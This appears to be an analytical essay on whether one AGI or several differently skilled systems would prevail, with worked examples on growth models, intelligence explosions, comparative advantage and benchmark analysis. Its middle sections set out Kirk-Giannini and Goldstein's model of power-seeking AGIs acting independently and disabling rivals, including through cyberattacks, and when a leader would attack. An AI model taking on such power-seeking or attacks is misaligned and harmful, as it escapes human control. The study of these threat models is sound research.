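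Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* came out before the boom in foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, accepts much of his model but objects that he neglected foundation models. His report left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

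Spreading the cost of a foundation model across many tasks favours a few large developers with general models over many small developers that each specialise. In a hypothetical example, training a separate model from scratch costs $10 million per task, while a foundation model costs $300 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each task. A hundred tasks would then cost $1 billion with separate models and $400 million with the foundation model. The foundation model is cheaper for anyone with more than 33 tasks to automate, and the saving grows with each additional task.

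Drexler restated his position in an article also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, which takes account of large language models and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. On this view, many services can share a foundation model as a component. The services can still be bounded, but the case for different strengths is weaker, because a hundred services built on one model would probably share many of its weaknesses.

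Customers may prefer a general agent to separate services. With separate services, somebody has to divide a large job into parts, choose a service for each, pass on the background information and check that the results fit together. A general agent could do all of that itself. It would appeal most to an owner who only wants more money and does not mind how the agent earns it. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, since they can take its advice and still choose for themselves. That is plausible where decisions are few and slow. But a company whose rivals let agents act thousands of times a day would be at a disadvantage if people had to approve every step.

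Drexler's model also leaves open who owns the services. If one company controlled the best translator, programmer, negotiator and research system, together with the means of making new ones, it could dominate without building a single all-purpose agent. Genewein and colleagues expect competition to remain at least for the work today's AI can do, which they think will become so cheap and standardised that customers can easily switch suppliers. But customers can switch easily only if the suppliers are good at much the same things, so this argument favours several systems with similar strengths.

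### Trade-offs under a limited budget

In a 2019 conversation that AI Impacts summarised, Hanson said that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. Limited resources give developers one reason to specialise, since computing power used for mathematics is not available for negotiation.

Trade-offs in training produce different strengths among developers with similar resources, but a developer with enough resources can outperform the specialists at every skill. Suppose a system's score at a skill is the square root of the training units used on it, and two developers have 100 units each. One puts 80 into mathematics and 20 into negotiation, scoring 8.9 and 4.5, and the other does the reverse. Neither can improve its weaker skill without weakening the stronger one. A third developer with 200 units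 can put 100 into each skill and score 10 in both.

The result also depends on how much the skills have in common. If 40 of the units teach reading and logic that both subjects use, the first developer's negotiation score rises from 4.5 to about 7.7 without any extra units. Reaching 8.9 in both subjects would then take 120 units instead of 160. The more learning carries over between subjects, the more even the scores are and the fewer units it takes to build a general system. In effect, Yudkowsky's toaster argument is that most learning carries over, while Hanson's remark about tools is that much of it does not.

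Running costs matter as well as training costs, because a large general model may need more computing for each answer than a small specialist. Engineers can reduce this extra computing with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some parts of the network for each input. Genewein and colleagues credit such designs with making trillion-parameter models affordable to run.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

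People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no AI can be best at everything. David Wolpert published versions for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997. The 1997 theorem covers methods that search a finite set for the best point and never test the same point twice. All such methods have exactly the same average performance over every possible way of assigning values to the points, if each way counts equally.

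A small prediction game shows why. Two programs receive the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and must predict the third. Repeater predicts that the third digit will match the second, and Switcher predicts that it will differ. Of the eight possible strings, Repeater is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and Switcher is right for the other four. If all eight are equally likely, each program is right half the time, and no other program could do better.

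Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up four times as often as any other string. Repeater is then right 71 per cent of the time and Switcher 29 per cent, because Repeater's assumption happens to suit a world with more repetition than change.

The theorems do not rule out a dominant AGI. They prove that a learner with no assumptions about the world does no better than guessing, and that a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others if every conceivable problem counts equally. But nearly all conceivable problems have no pattern to learn. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of 100 zeros and ones can be described in fewer than 90 zeros and ones. A system could therefore beat its rivals at mathematics, programming, negotiation and everything else people pay for, while doing worse than them on problems with no pattern.

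### Ranking every agent on one scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the DeepMind report, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that drops the assumption of equal weights. It covers every environment that a computer program could generate, each with a reward for doing well. An agent's score is the sum, over all these environments, of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> × *V*, where *V* is the agent's expected reward in the environment and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight.

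With only three environments, the sum for two imaginary agents, P and Q, looks like this:

| *K* | Weight | P's reward | Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.575 | 0.613 |

Q ranks higher, but P still does better in the simplest environment. The ranking can also depend on the programming language that defines *K*. If another language made the second and third programs one bit longer, P would lead by 0.513 to 0.456. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice.

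AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term reward. It does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Genewein and colleagues say that a more specialised system, such as a large transformer, may beat it on a particular benchmark, but that AIXI, given the same training data, would eventually win as the range of tasks widened. No computer can run AIXI, and the simplest approximations need very rapidly increasing computing power to improve steadily.

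A single scale of intelligence is compatible with several systems that have different strengths. So is the report's standard for superintelligence, which is outperforming, in virtually all fields, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. But universal intelligence gives no reason to expect several such systems. A single system could just as well beat all the others in every field people care about.

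### Why the weaker system might still get work

Even a system that is worse at everything can be worth using. David Ricardo made the classic argument for this in 1817, writing about trade between countries, and economists call it comparative advantage. Suppose system D can write 12 programs or negotiate 6 contracts in an hour, while system C can write 2 programs or negotiate 3 contracts. D is better at both, but in the time it takes to negotiate one contract, D could write 2 programs, while C could write only two-thirds of one.

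If C and D each have ten hours, split their time equally between programs and contracts, and their owners do not trade, they produce 70 programs and 45 contracts in total. If C instead spends all its time on contracts, and D spends 2.5 hours on contracts and 7.5 on programs, they produce 90 programs and the same 45 contracts. C's owner can then trade 15 contracts to D's owner for 15 programs.

| | D's owner ends with | C's owner ends with |
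|---|---|---|
| No trade | 60 programs, 30 contracts | 10 programs, 15 contracts |
| Trade | 75 programs, 30 contracts | 15 programs, 15 contracts |

Both owners gain, and C has a full day's work.

Yudkowsky saw a weakness in this argument when he applied it to people working alongside much faster AIs. Training, supervising and checking a worker takes time and money, and a worker the employer doesn't trust may not be worth hiring. C could be shut out for the same reasons. D takes ten minutes to negotiate a contract and five to write the program that its owner trades for one of C's contracts, so the trade saves D five minutes. If D has to spend more than five minutes checking C's contract, its owner would do better not to trade.

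Copying is a greater threat to C. The worked example allows only ten hours of D's time, just as Ricardo assumed that a country could not import more workers. But software has no such limit. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying among the main advantages of digital minds, since a copy keeps everything the original has learned. Suppose someone deletes C and runs a second copy of D on its hardware. The two copies can negotiate the 45 contracts in 7.5 hours and write 150 programs in the remaining 12.5, compared with 90 when C did the contracts. There is then no reason to run C unless it has some other advantage.

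C could still compete on price. If D costs $6 an hour to run, each of its contracts costs $1, so C gets the work only if it costs less than $3 an hour to run. C might also stay in use on older chips that cannot run D, or because D's owner charges high prices or limits the number of copies. C's owner may have private data that makes C better than D at some contracts. Any of these could keep several systems in use, but none follows from comparative advantage alone.

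D's owner could close some of those gaps by specialising its own copies. Genewein and colleagues describe how an AI might replay many lifetimes' worth of experience to train a specialist, then run as many instances of it as customers need. One owner would then have many specialists with different strengths. They also imagine a market of highly diverse specialist and generalist systems, and do not say which outcome is more likely.

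Having work also doesn't give C's owner much power. In the example, trade leaves D's owner with five times as many programs as C's owner and twice as many contracts. Of the 20 extra programs, 15 go to D's owner and 5 to C's. If both owners spend their gains on more computing, trade will widen the gap even though it benefits them both.

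## Formal models of whether the first system stays ahead

Researchers have built formal models of how developers grow and what the leader does with its advantage. Both affect how fast the gap between two developers widens and when it becomes large enough to matter. In the simplest models, both developers follow the same growth path, but one starts later.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

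Suppose the leader's ability doubles every *T* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months later. After *t* months, the leader's ability is 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> and the follower's is 2<sup>(*t*−*L*)/*T*</sup>. The ratio between them is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>, which stays constant because it doesn't depend on *t*.

If ability doubles every six months, a one-month lead makes the leader 1.12 times as able as the follower. If ability doubles every quarter of a month, the same lead makes the leader 16 times as able. A developer that hopes to win through growth alone therefore needs a doubling time much shorter than its lead.

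That condition is hard to meet at the current pace of training. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new top-level system takes about three months, though developers can improve a finished system much faster. If every improvement needed its own training run, a developer with a one-month lead would be only a third of a run ahead.

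The leader may also face several followers at once. At a ratio of 1.12, any two followers who pool their efforts outweigh the leader, while at a ratio of 16 it would take seventeen. Adding abilities together is crude, since a group of average chess players doesn't play like a grandmaster. It is more reasonable when the outcome depends mainly on how much work or computing each side can contribute.

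Exponential growth assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. If AI speeds up its own development, doublings could get shorter and shorter, and the curve could become hyperbolic. On the simplest hyperbolic curve, ability is 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of months left until the formula gives infinity, known as the blow-up point. A follower with a lag of *L* months has *s* + *L* months left, so the ratio is (*s* + *L*)/*s*. For a lag of one month, it rises like this:

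| Months until the leader's blow-up point | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

The leader is one month ahead in every row. On this curve, a developer can pull far ahead in ability without extending its lead in time.

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the curve must eventually flatten. If both developers face the same limit, the follower reaches it a month after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities falls back to one. The leader is therefore far ahead only briefly, unless it uses that time to stop the follower from catching up.

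The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If growth rates keep rising for long enough, the leading country could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, but Forethought argues that it would have to try hard.

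### Whether each improvement comes faster than the last

Which curve applies depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than research problems get harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study this question for the case where AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware is fixed.

Their toy model begins with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that requires 18 papers, the four AGIs then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

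If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then last 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, which adds up to eight months, this version's blow-up point.

For the real world, Eth and Davidson use a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Growth is exponential if *r* is one, slows down if *r* is lower and speeds up if *r* is higher. An *r* of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35 per cent longer than the last, while an *r* of 3 makes each take 37 per cent less time.

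The model has only one developer, but we can easily add a follower that starts 30 days later and takes the same path. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the leader is twice as capable as the follower when the follower starts.

| *r* | Days for the leader's first five doublings | Ratio when the follower starts | Ratio after the leader's fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 296 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 150 | 2 | 2 |
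| 3 | 73 | 2 | 10 |

The same 30-day lead nearly disappears in one case and becomes a tenfold advantage in another. All three rows assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, so they understate how well a follower that can copy would do.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, which is below the threshold. These figures cover only efficiency gains. After allowing for improvements in what AI can do, their best guess for AI software as a whole is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

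The most serious problem with these estimates is that researchers' computing power grew throughout the period covered. If the extra experiments this allowed caused much of the progress, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

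That makes an *r* above one plausible, but *r* would also have to stay above one for the leader to stay ahead. Any fixed amount of hardware has some limit to what it can do, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. If *r* drops below one after a few doublings, the leader gets a burst of progress, but the follower then catches up.

### Explosions that need chips and factories

AI could improve more than software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in how much of the supply chain AI has to take over.

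| Type | Work that AI must automate | Slowest step | Chance that progress speeds up | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new systems: months | About 50% | Possibly a single country or company |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Making enough new chips: many months | About 75% | The owners of AI and the chip industry |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | About 90% | Owners spread across many countries and industries |

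The percentages are rough and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because each type adds a source of improvement to the ones above it. For instance, robots that build robots can double their output by doubling their number, even without new discoveries.

The hyperbolic formula assumes that each developer owns everything its growth requires. In a full-stack explosion, the kind most likely to speed up, a company with the best AI software would still need chips, factories, energy and mines that belong to others, and those suppliers could sell to its rivals too. This kind of explosion is therefore the least likely to put a single developer in charge.

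Suppliers would have less influence if a large software explosion came first. Davidson and colleagues describe a rapid scenario in which software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. In their bumpy scenario, software stalls after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for slow industrial growth. This would give followers much more time to respond, even though AI might end up equally advanced in both scenarios.

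### Attacking before the follower can defend itself

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leader that tries to disable its rivals, whereas in the models described so far the leader only grows. They assume that at least one AGI acts on its own, wants power and would benefit from removing any system that could interfere with its plans.

Their lag-attack-defence model uses four lengths of time:

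- *Takeoff time* is how long an AGI takes to become free to act and capable of planning an attack or a defence. This is narrower than the usual meaning of takeoff, because it can end well before superintelligence.
- *Lag time* is how much later the second AGI begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long it needs, after takeoff, to prepare a defence.

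In the basic version there are two AGIs, and both know which is ahead. The leader attacks and the follower defends itself, each as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a system that has not finished its defence and fails against one that has. The two act only once, neither sees the other's choice, and they cannot strike a deal.

The leader is ready to attack after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one system wins if

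attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the lag is 30 days, the attack time is 20 days and the defence time is 10 days, the leader strikes 20 days after its takeoff ends. The follower would not be safe until day 40, so it loses. If the lag is only 5 days, the follower is safe on day 15 and both systems survive. With these attack and defence times, the leader wins only if the lag is more than 10 days.

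Because takeoff time cancels out, a ten-year takeoff and a one-month takeoff give the same result as long as the other three times stay the same. This conflicts with Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom also thought the shape of the takeoff mattered, because one that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between two projects. In the basic model that gap has no effect, because a completed defence works equally well against an attacker twice as able and one a thousand times as able. This is a strong assumption, and it leaves out the gap that the growth models measure.

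Nobody knows the three remaining times, but the model can also take ranges. Suppose each follows a normal distribution, independently of the others:

| | Mean (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | 10 | 3 |
| Attack time | 20 | 4 |
| Defence time | 8 | 3 |

On average, lag plus defence comes to 18 days, two days less than the attack time. The standard deviation of this difference is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations, √34, or about 5.8 days. The chance of a single winner is the chance that a normal variable with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 5.8 is above zero, which is about 37 per cent. Raising the average lag by four days, to 14, increases it to 63 per cent. When the times are this close, small errors in estimating them can change the chance of a single winner considerably.

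Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it quite likely that defence takes longer than attack, and that the lag is longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner in the basic model. Their evidence on defence comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one hole the defender has missed. If a program has 100 equally obscure holes and each side finds one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker uses is only 1 per cent. If the defender finds 90, the attack fails 90 per cent of the time. The balance can therefore shift towards defence as both sides invest more, and AI may make that investment cheap.

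Scarce resources can help the follower too. In one of their examples, attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, attack takes 150 days while the lag plus defence takes 126, so the follower survives with 24 days to spare.

### What changes with more realistic choices

An AGI that can win might still prefer not to attack. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leading AGI choose, it attacks only if the expected value of attacking is greater than that of leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it needs more than a 60 per cent chance of success, so it would hold back at 37 per cent. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, it needs only more than a 20 per cent chance, so it would attack at 37 per cent.

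They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This follows from their view that victory would be worth far more to the leader than peace. The difference would be much smaller for an AGI that could get most of what it wanted through trade, or that cared little about the distant future.

Letting either system attack or defend changes little. The follower can catch the leader undefended only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. The leader's attack could also arrive while the follower is still preparing its own.

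Uncertainty about which AGI is ahead makes a bigger difference. An AGI that might be the follower has to allow for an imminent attack by another, and its worst outcome is to be attacked without a defence. This makes defending itself more attractive and attacking less attractive.

More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader must defeat all of them. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and those chances are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 41 per cent with four rivals and 11 per cent with ten. But if the rivals run the same software, one attack could defeat them all, and the leader's chance would then stay close to 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect AGIs with different vulnerabilities to be harder to defeat as a group.

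They assume that an attack either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. They leave replacing this rule to later work, but suggest alternatives, including a formula from the economics of conflict. If the leader uses computing *C*₁ in the conflict and the follower uses *C*₂, the leader's chance of winning is *C*₁<sup>*m*</sup>/(*C*₁<sup>*m*</sup> + *C*₂<sup>*m*</sup>), where a higher *m* makes an advantage in computing count for more. With *m* set to one, a leader with 1.12 times the follower's computing has a 53 per cent chance, and a leader with 16 times as much has a 94 per cent chance. The shape of the takeoff would then matter again, because it affects how large the ratio becomes before the two sides fight.

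### Whether the systems have to fight

The most doubtful assumption in the basic model is that the two AGIs cannot bargain. Fighting uses up resources they could otherwise divide, so there is usually some agreement both would prefer. For example, the leader might have a 70 per cent chance of winning all of 100 disputed units of resources, and each side would use up 10 units in the fight. The leader could then expect 60 units from fighting and the follower 20, so both would do better with any split that gives the leader between 60 and 80.

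Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who identified two reasons why rational rivals may go to war. The rivals may have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both reasons would apply to AGIs. They also think a follower would gain nothing by making concessions to a leader, because the leader could accept them and then attack.

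The problem of trust is worst if the leader is getting stronger. If its chance of winning rises from 70 to 90 per cent a year later, it can expect 80 units from a fight, and it will break any agreement that gives it less. If the chance stays at 70 per cent, an agreement that gives the leader 70 units and the follower 30 is still better for both than fighting.

They argue that the leader's chances will stay the same or improve as long as ability grows at least linearly. That holds if the outcome depends on the difference in ability, but not if it depends on the ratio. A system with an ability of 20 is twice as able as one with 10, but after both gain 90, it is only 1.1 times as able. If ratios decide conflicts, linear growth would weaken the leader's position, exponential growth would leave it unchanged, and only faster-than-exponential growth would improve it. Bargaining is therefore most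 likely to succeed in exactly those futures where growth alone would not produce a single winner.

Research on rivalry between states also treats war as a choice. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a small stock of weapons is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards attackers, their welfare falls and then rises. In this model, rivals can coexist while both remain able to attack.

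Peace may be harder to reach between AGIs than between states, because one successful cyberattack might disable an AGI for good, whereas states usually survive a first strike. But developers might be able to build AGIs that tell the truth and keep agreements. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that bargaining would favour the survival of several systems, the outcome they consider safer for people.

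The model is also of little use for understanding AGIs that remain under human control. A company that used its AGI to attack a competitor's would risk prosecution, and a government that attacked a rival's would risk retaliation with conventional or nuclear weapons. The value of a failed attack in the model should include those risks, and perhaps the value of a successful one should too.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

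A leader might not need to attack if its income lets it build better AI, which then increases its income further. Sytsma (2026), at the policy research organisation RAND, models this loop for two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where this feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Such an advantage gives the leader resources, but not necessarily control over the follower.

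The model tracks the gap between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. When investment adjusts slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Together these gaps determine the gap in income.

Each gap affects the others. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more use. Followers copy technology, adopt it themselves and build their own data centres, which tends to narrow the gaps.

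Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the two economies is squared. Doubling the gap twice raises a ratio of 2 to 4 and then to 16. The key parameter measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. When it is −0.14, copying halves the gap about every five years if nothing else changes it. A positive value means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is how Sytsma models an intelligence explosion.

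A gap can also widen without one. Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but each gap also adds to the other. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If both strengths are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and both gaps close. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps grow, even though copying is just as fast as before.

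Sytsma works through four cases, according to whether hardware limits the use of AI and how fast investment responds.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The gap widens if better AI and wider use reinforce each other strongly enough | The shortage slows the leader, unless its income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same feedback decides the outcome, but the income gap takes longer to appear | The gap can widen gradually as income, hardware, use and technology build on one another |

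A hardware shortage can therefore help either side. It slows the leader at first, but later protects the leader if the leader can afford new chips and the follower cannot.

Since most of the parameters are highly uncertain, Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. He drew each uncertain parameter from a wide range of equally likely values. The leader started with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He ran each of these durations with both fast and slow investment, for a total of 4,000 simulated 20-year histories across the eight combinations.

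| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| Average of all eight combinations | | 21.1% | 28.3% | 50.6% |

Nearly four-fifths of the runs ended in what Sytsma counts as a decisive economic advantage, but the size of that advantage varied widely. In the runs where the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged about 1.3 times the follower's, which few people would call dominance. The 100-fold runs, by contrast, would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades.

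A longer head start mainly affected how wide the gap became within 20 years, and hardly affected how often it widened. In this model, a temporary lead does not create the feedback, but it gives the feedback a larger initial gap to widen.

### How much the starting assumptions decide

Sytsma's percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they do not measure how likely dominance is in the real world. He drew the technology feedback from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had an intelligence explosion built in. In this model, any positive value eventually widens the gap.

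The breakdown of the 100-fold runs shows how much this matters.

| Main driver of the 100-fold gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Better AI and wider use reinforcing each other | 2 | 0.1% |

Dividing these by the expected number of runs of each type gives a 100-fold gap in roughly 78 per cent of runs with an intelligence explosion and 5 per cent of runs without one. Someone who puts the chance of such an explosion at only one in five, but accepts the rest of the model, should expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent.

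Sytsma bases the top of the range on Eth and Davidson's work on how much automated research could speed up software progress. He assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress is relevant to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5. Because his model assumes the speed-up, it is not independent evidence that an intelligence explosion would happen.

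The conversion is also loose. If the leader grows faster by a constant amount, the logarithmic gap widens steadily, but a positive feedback parameter makes it widen at an increasing pace, which is a stronger claim. The two rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the parameter gives the leader a larger growth advantage than the original estimate would.

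Sytsma's main conclusion is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. In the model, an explosion does eventually produce that advantage, though not every run with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap within 20 years. If a decisive advantage means a 100-fold gap, the claim that an explosion is not necessary rests on 82 runs out of 4,000. In those runs, reinvestment alone produced extreme inequality, but only under an unusual combination of conditions.

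The cause of the gap still affects how well a follower can respond. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and use of AI once the leader's income is five times the follower's. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 68 per cent of those without one. Runs with an explosion also reached that gap sooner, after about ten years on average.

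The model leaves out some of the most likely responses to a growing lead. It includes only two economies, so followers cannot form an alliance. Copying also does not speed up as the gap widens, even though it becomes more worthwhile. Sytsma notes that if catch-up were stronger at large gaps, the gap could become large but stay finite instead of growing forever. He also assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, though he finds that keeping people necessary for some work would not rule out dominance.

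### One score for each system

None of these models represents a system that is better than its rival at one kind of work and worse at another. The growth models give each developer a single level of ability, and Sytsma's model has a single product and a technology that makes all labour more productive by the same proportion. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss only informally how differences between AGIs could make trade more valuable or attacks slower.

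Their model could accommodate one effect of different strengths. They point out that each AGI could have its own attack and defence times, though this would mean estimating more numbers. With an attack time of 20 days and a lag of 15, an ordinary follower that needs 10 days to defend itself loses. A follower that is especially good at computer security and needs only 4 days is safe by day 19, even if it is worse than the leader at everything else. If the lag were longer than 20 days, the follower would lose however quickly it could defend itself.

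The models' treatment of growth is harder to adapt to systems with different strengths. Systems A and B in the toy table have the same total score, but B might come out ahead in a model based on AI research because it is better at programming. How soon B then overtook A in mathematics would depend on how much of its progress in programming carried over to mathematics, and none of the models includes a parameter for that.

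## Measurements of how AI systems' abilities differ

The formal models represent ability as a single level. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, show how much this leaves out. If frontier models (the most capable at a given time) differ mainly in overall level, the leading one will usually be best at everything. But if their relative strengths differ, several of them could each be the best choice for some kind of work.

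### How much one number can explain

Principal component analysis is a common way to separate models' overall ability from their patterns of strengths and weaknesses. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the next most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. An example with six imaginary models shows what the method can reveal and hide.

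| Model | Year | Mathematics | Programming | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 2020 | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Old 2 | 2020 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 2020 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| New 1 | 2026 | 80 | 90 | 170 | −10 |
| New 2 | 2026 | 85 | 85 | 170 | 0 |
| New 3 | 2026 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 10 |

The sums of the two scores vary far more than the differences, so the sum is the first component. It accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, or spread, in the scores. The second component is the difference, which accounts for the other 1 per cent. But the three 2026 models have identical sums, so a customer choosing among them would care only about the difference.

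Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied the method to real models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component captured about half the variance. All the benchmarks had similar, positive weights, so this component is close to an average score. Epoch interprets it as general capability.

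The second component was hard to distinguish from what random numbers would produce. Models scored high on it if they were unusually good at agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and unusually weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

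Epoch's method may understate the differences. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. These estimates would have hidden any unusual strength a model had on a test with no score. The ten models at the two extremes also date from 2024 and 2025, so the analysis shows that companies can produce models with different profiles, but it doesn't show what the profiles are now.

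### Old and new models in one sample

In the table of imaginary models, the correlation between mathematics and programming scores is 0.97. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. Among the models from either year alone, the correlation is −1. It is close to 1 when the two years are combined because every new model beats every old one at both subjects.

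Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

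However, some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI warns that models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which helps explain high correlations even on benchmarks where current models differ. Using ranks reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, and the rank correlation in the imaginary table is still 0.54.

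In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores. After he subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, one component still explained 77 per cent, compared with a typical 40 to 60 per cent for people taking mental tests. The models therefore still differed mainly in overall level.

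Krakauer also found that the first component explained less of the variance over time. On four of the tests, its share fell from 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80 per cent among seven from the following months, and to 64 per cent among four released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This fits the idea that developers have begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish it. With only four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if their scores were completely unrelated.

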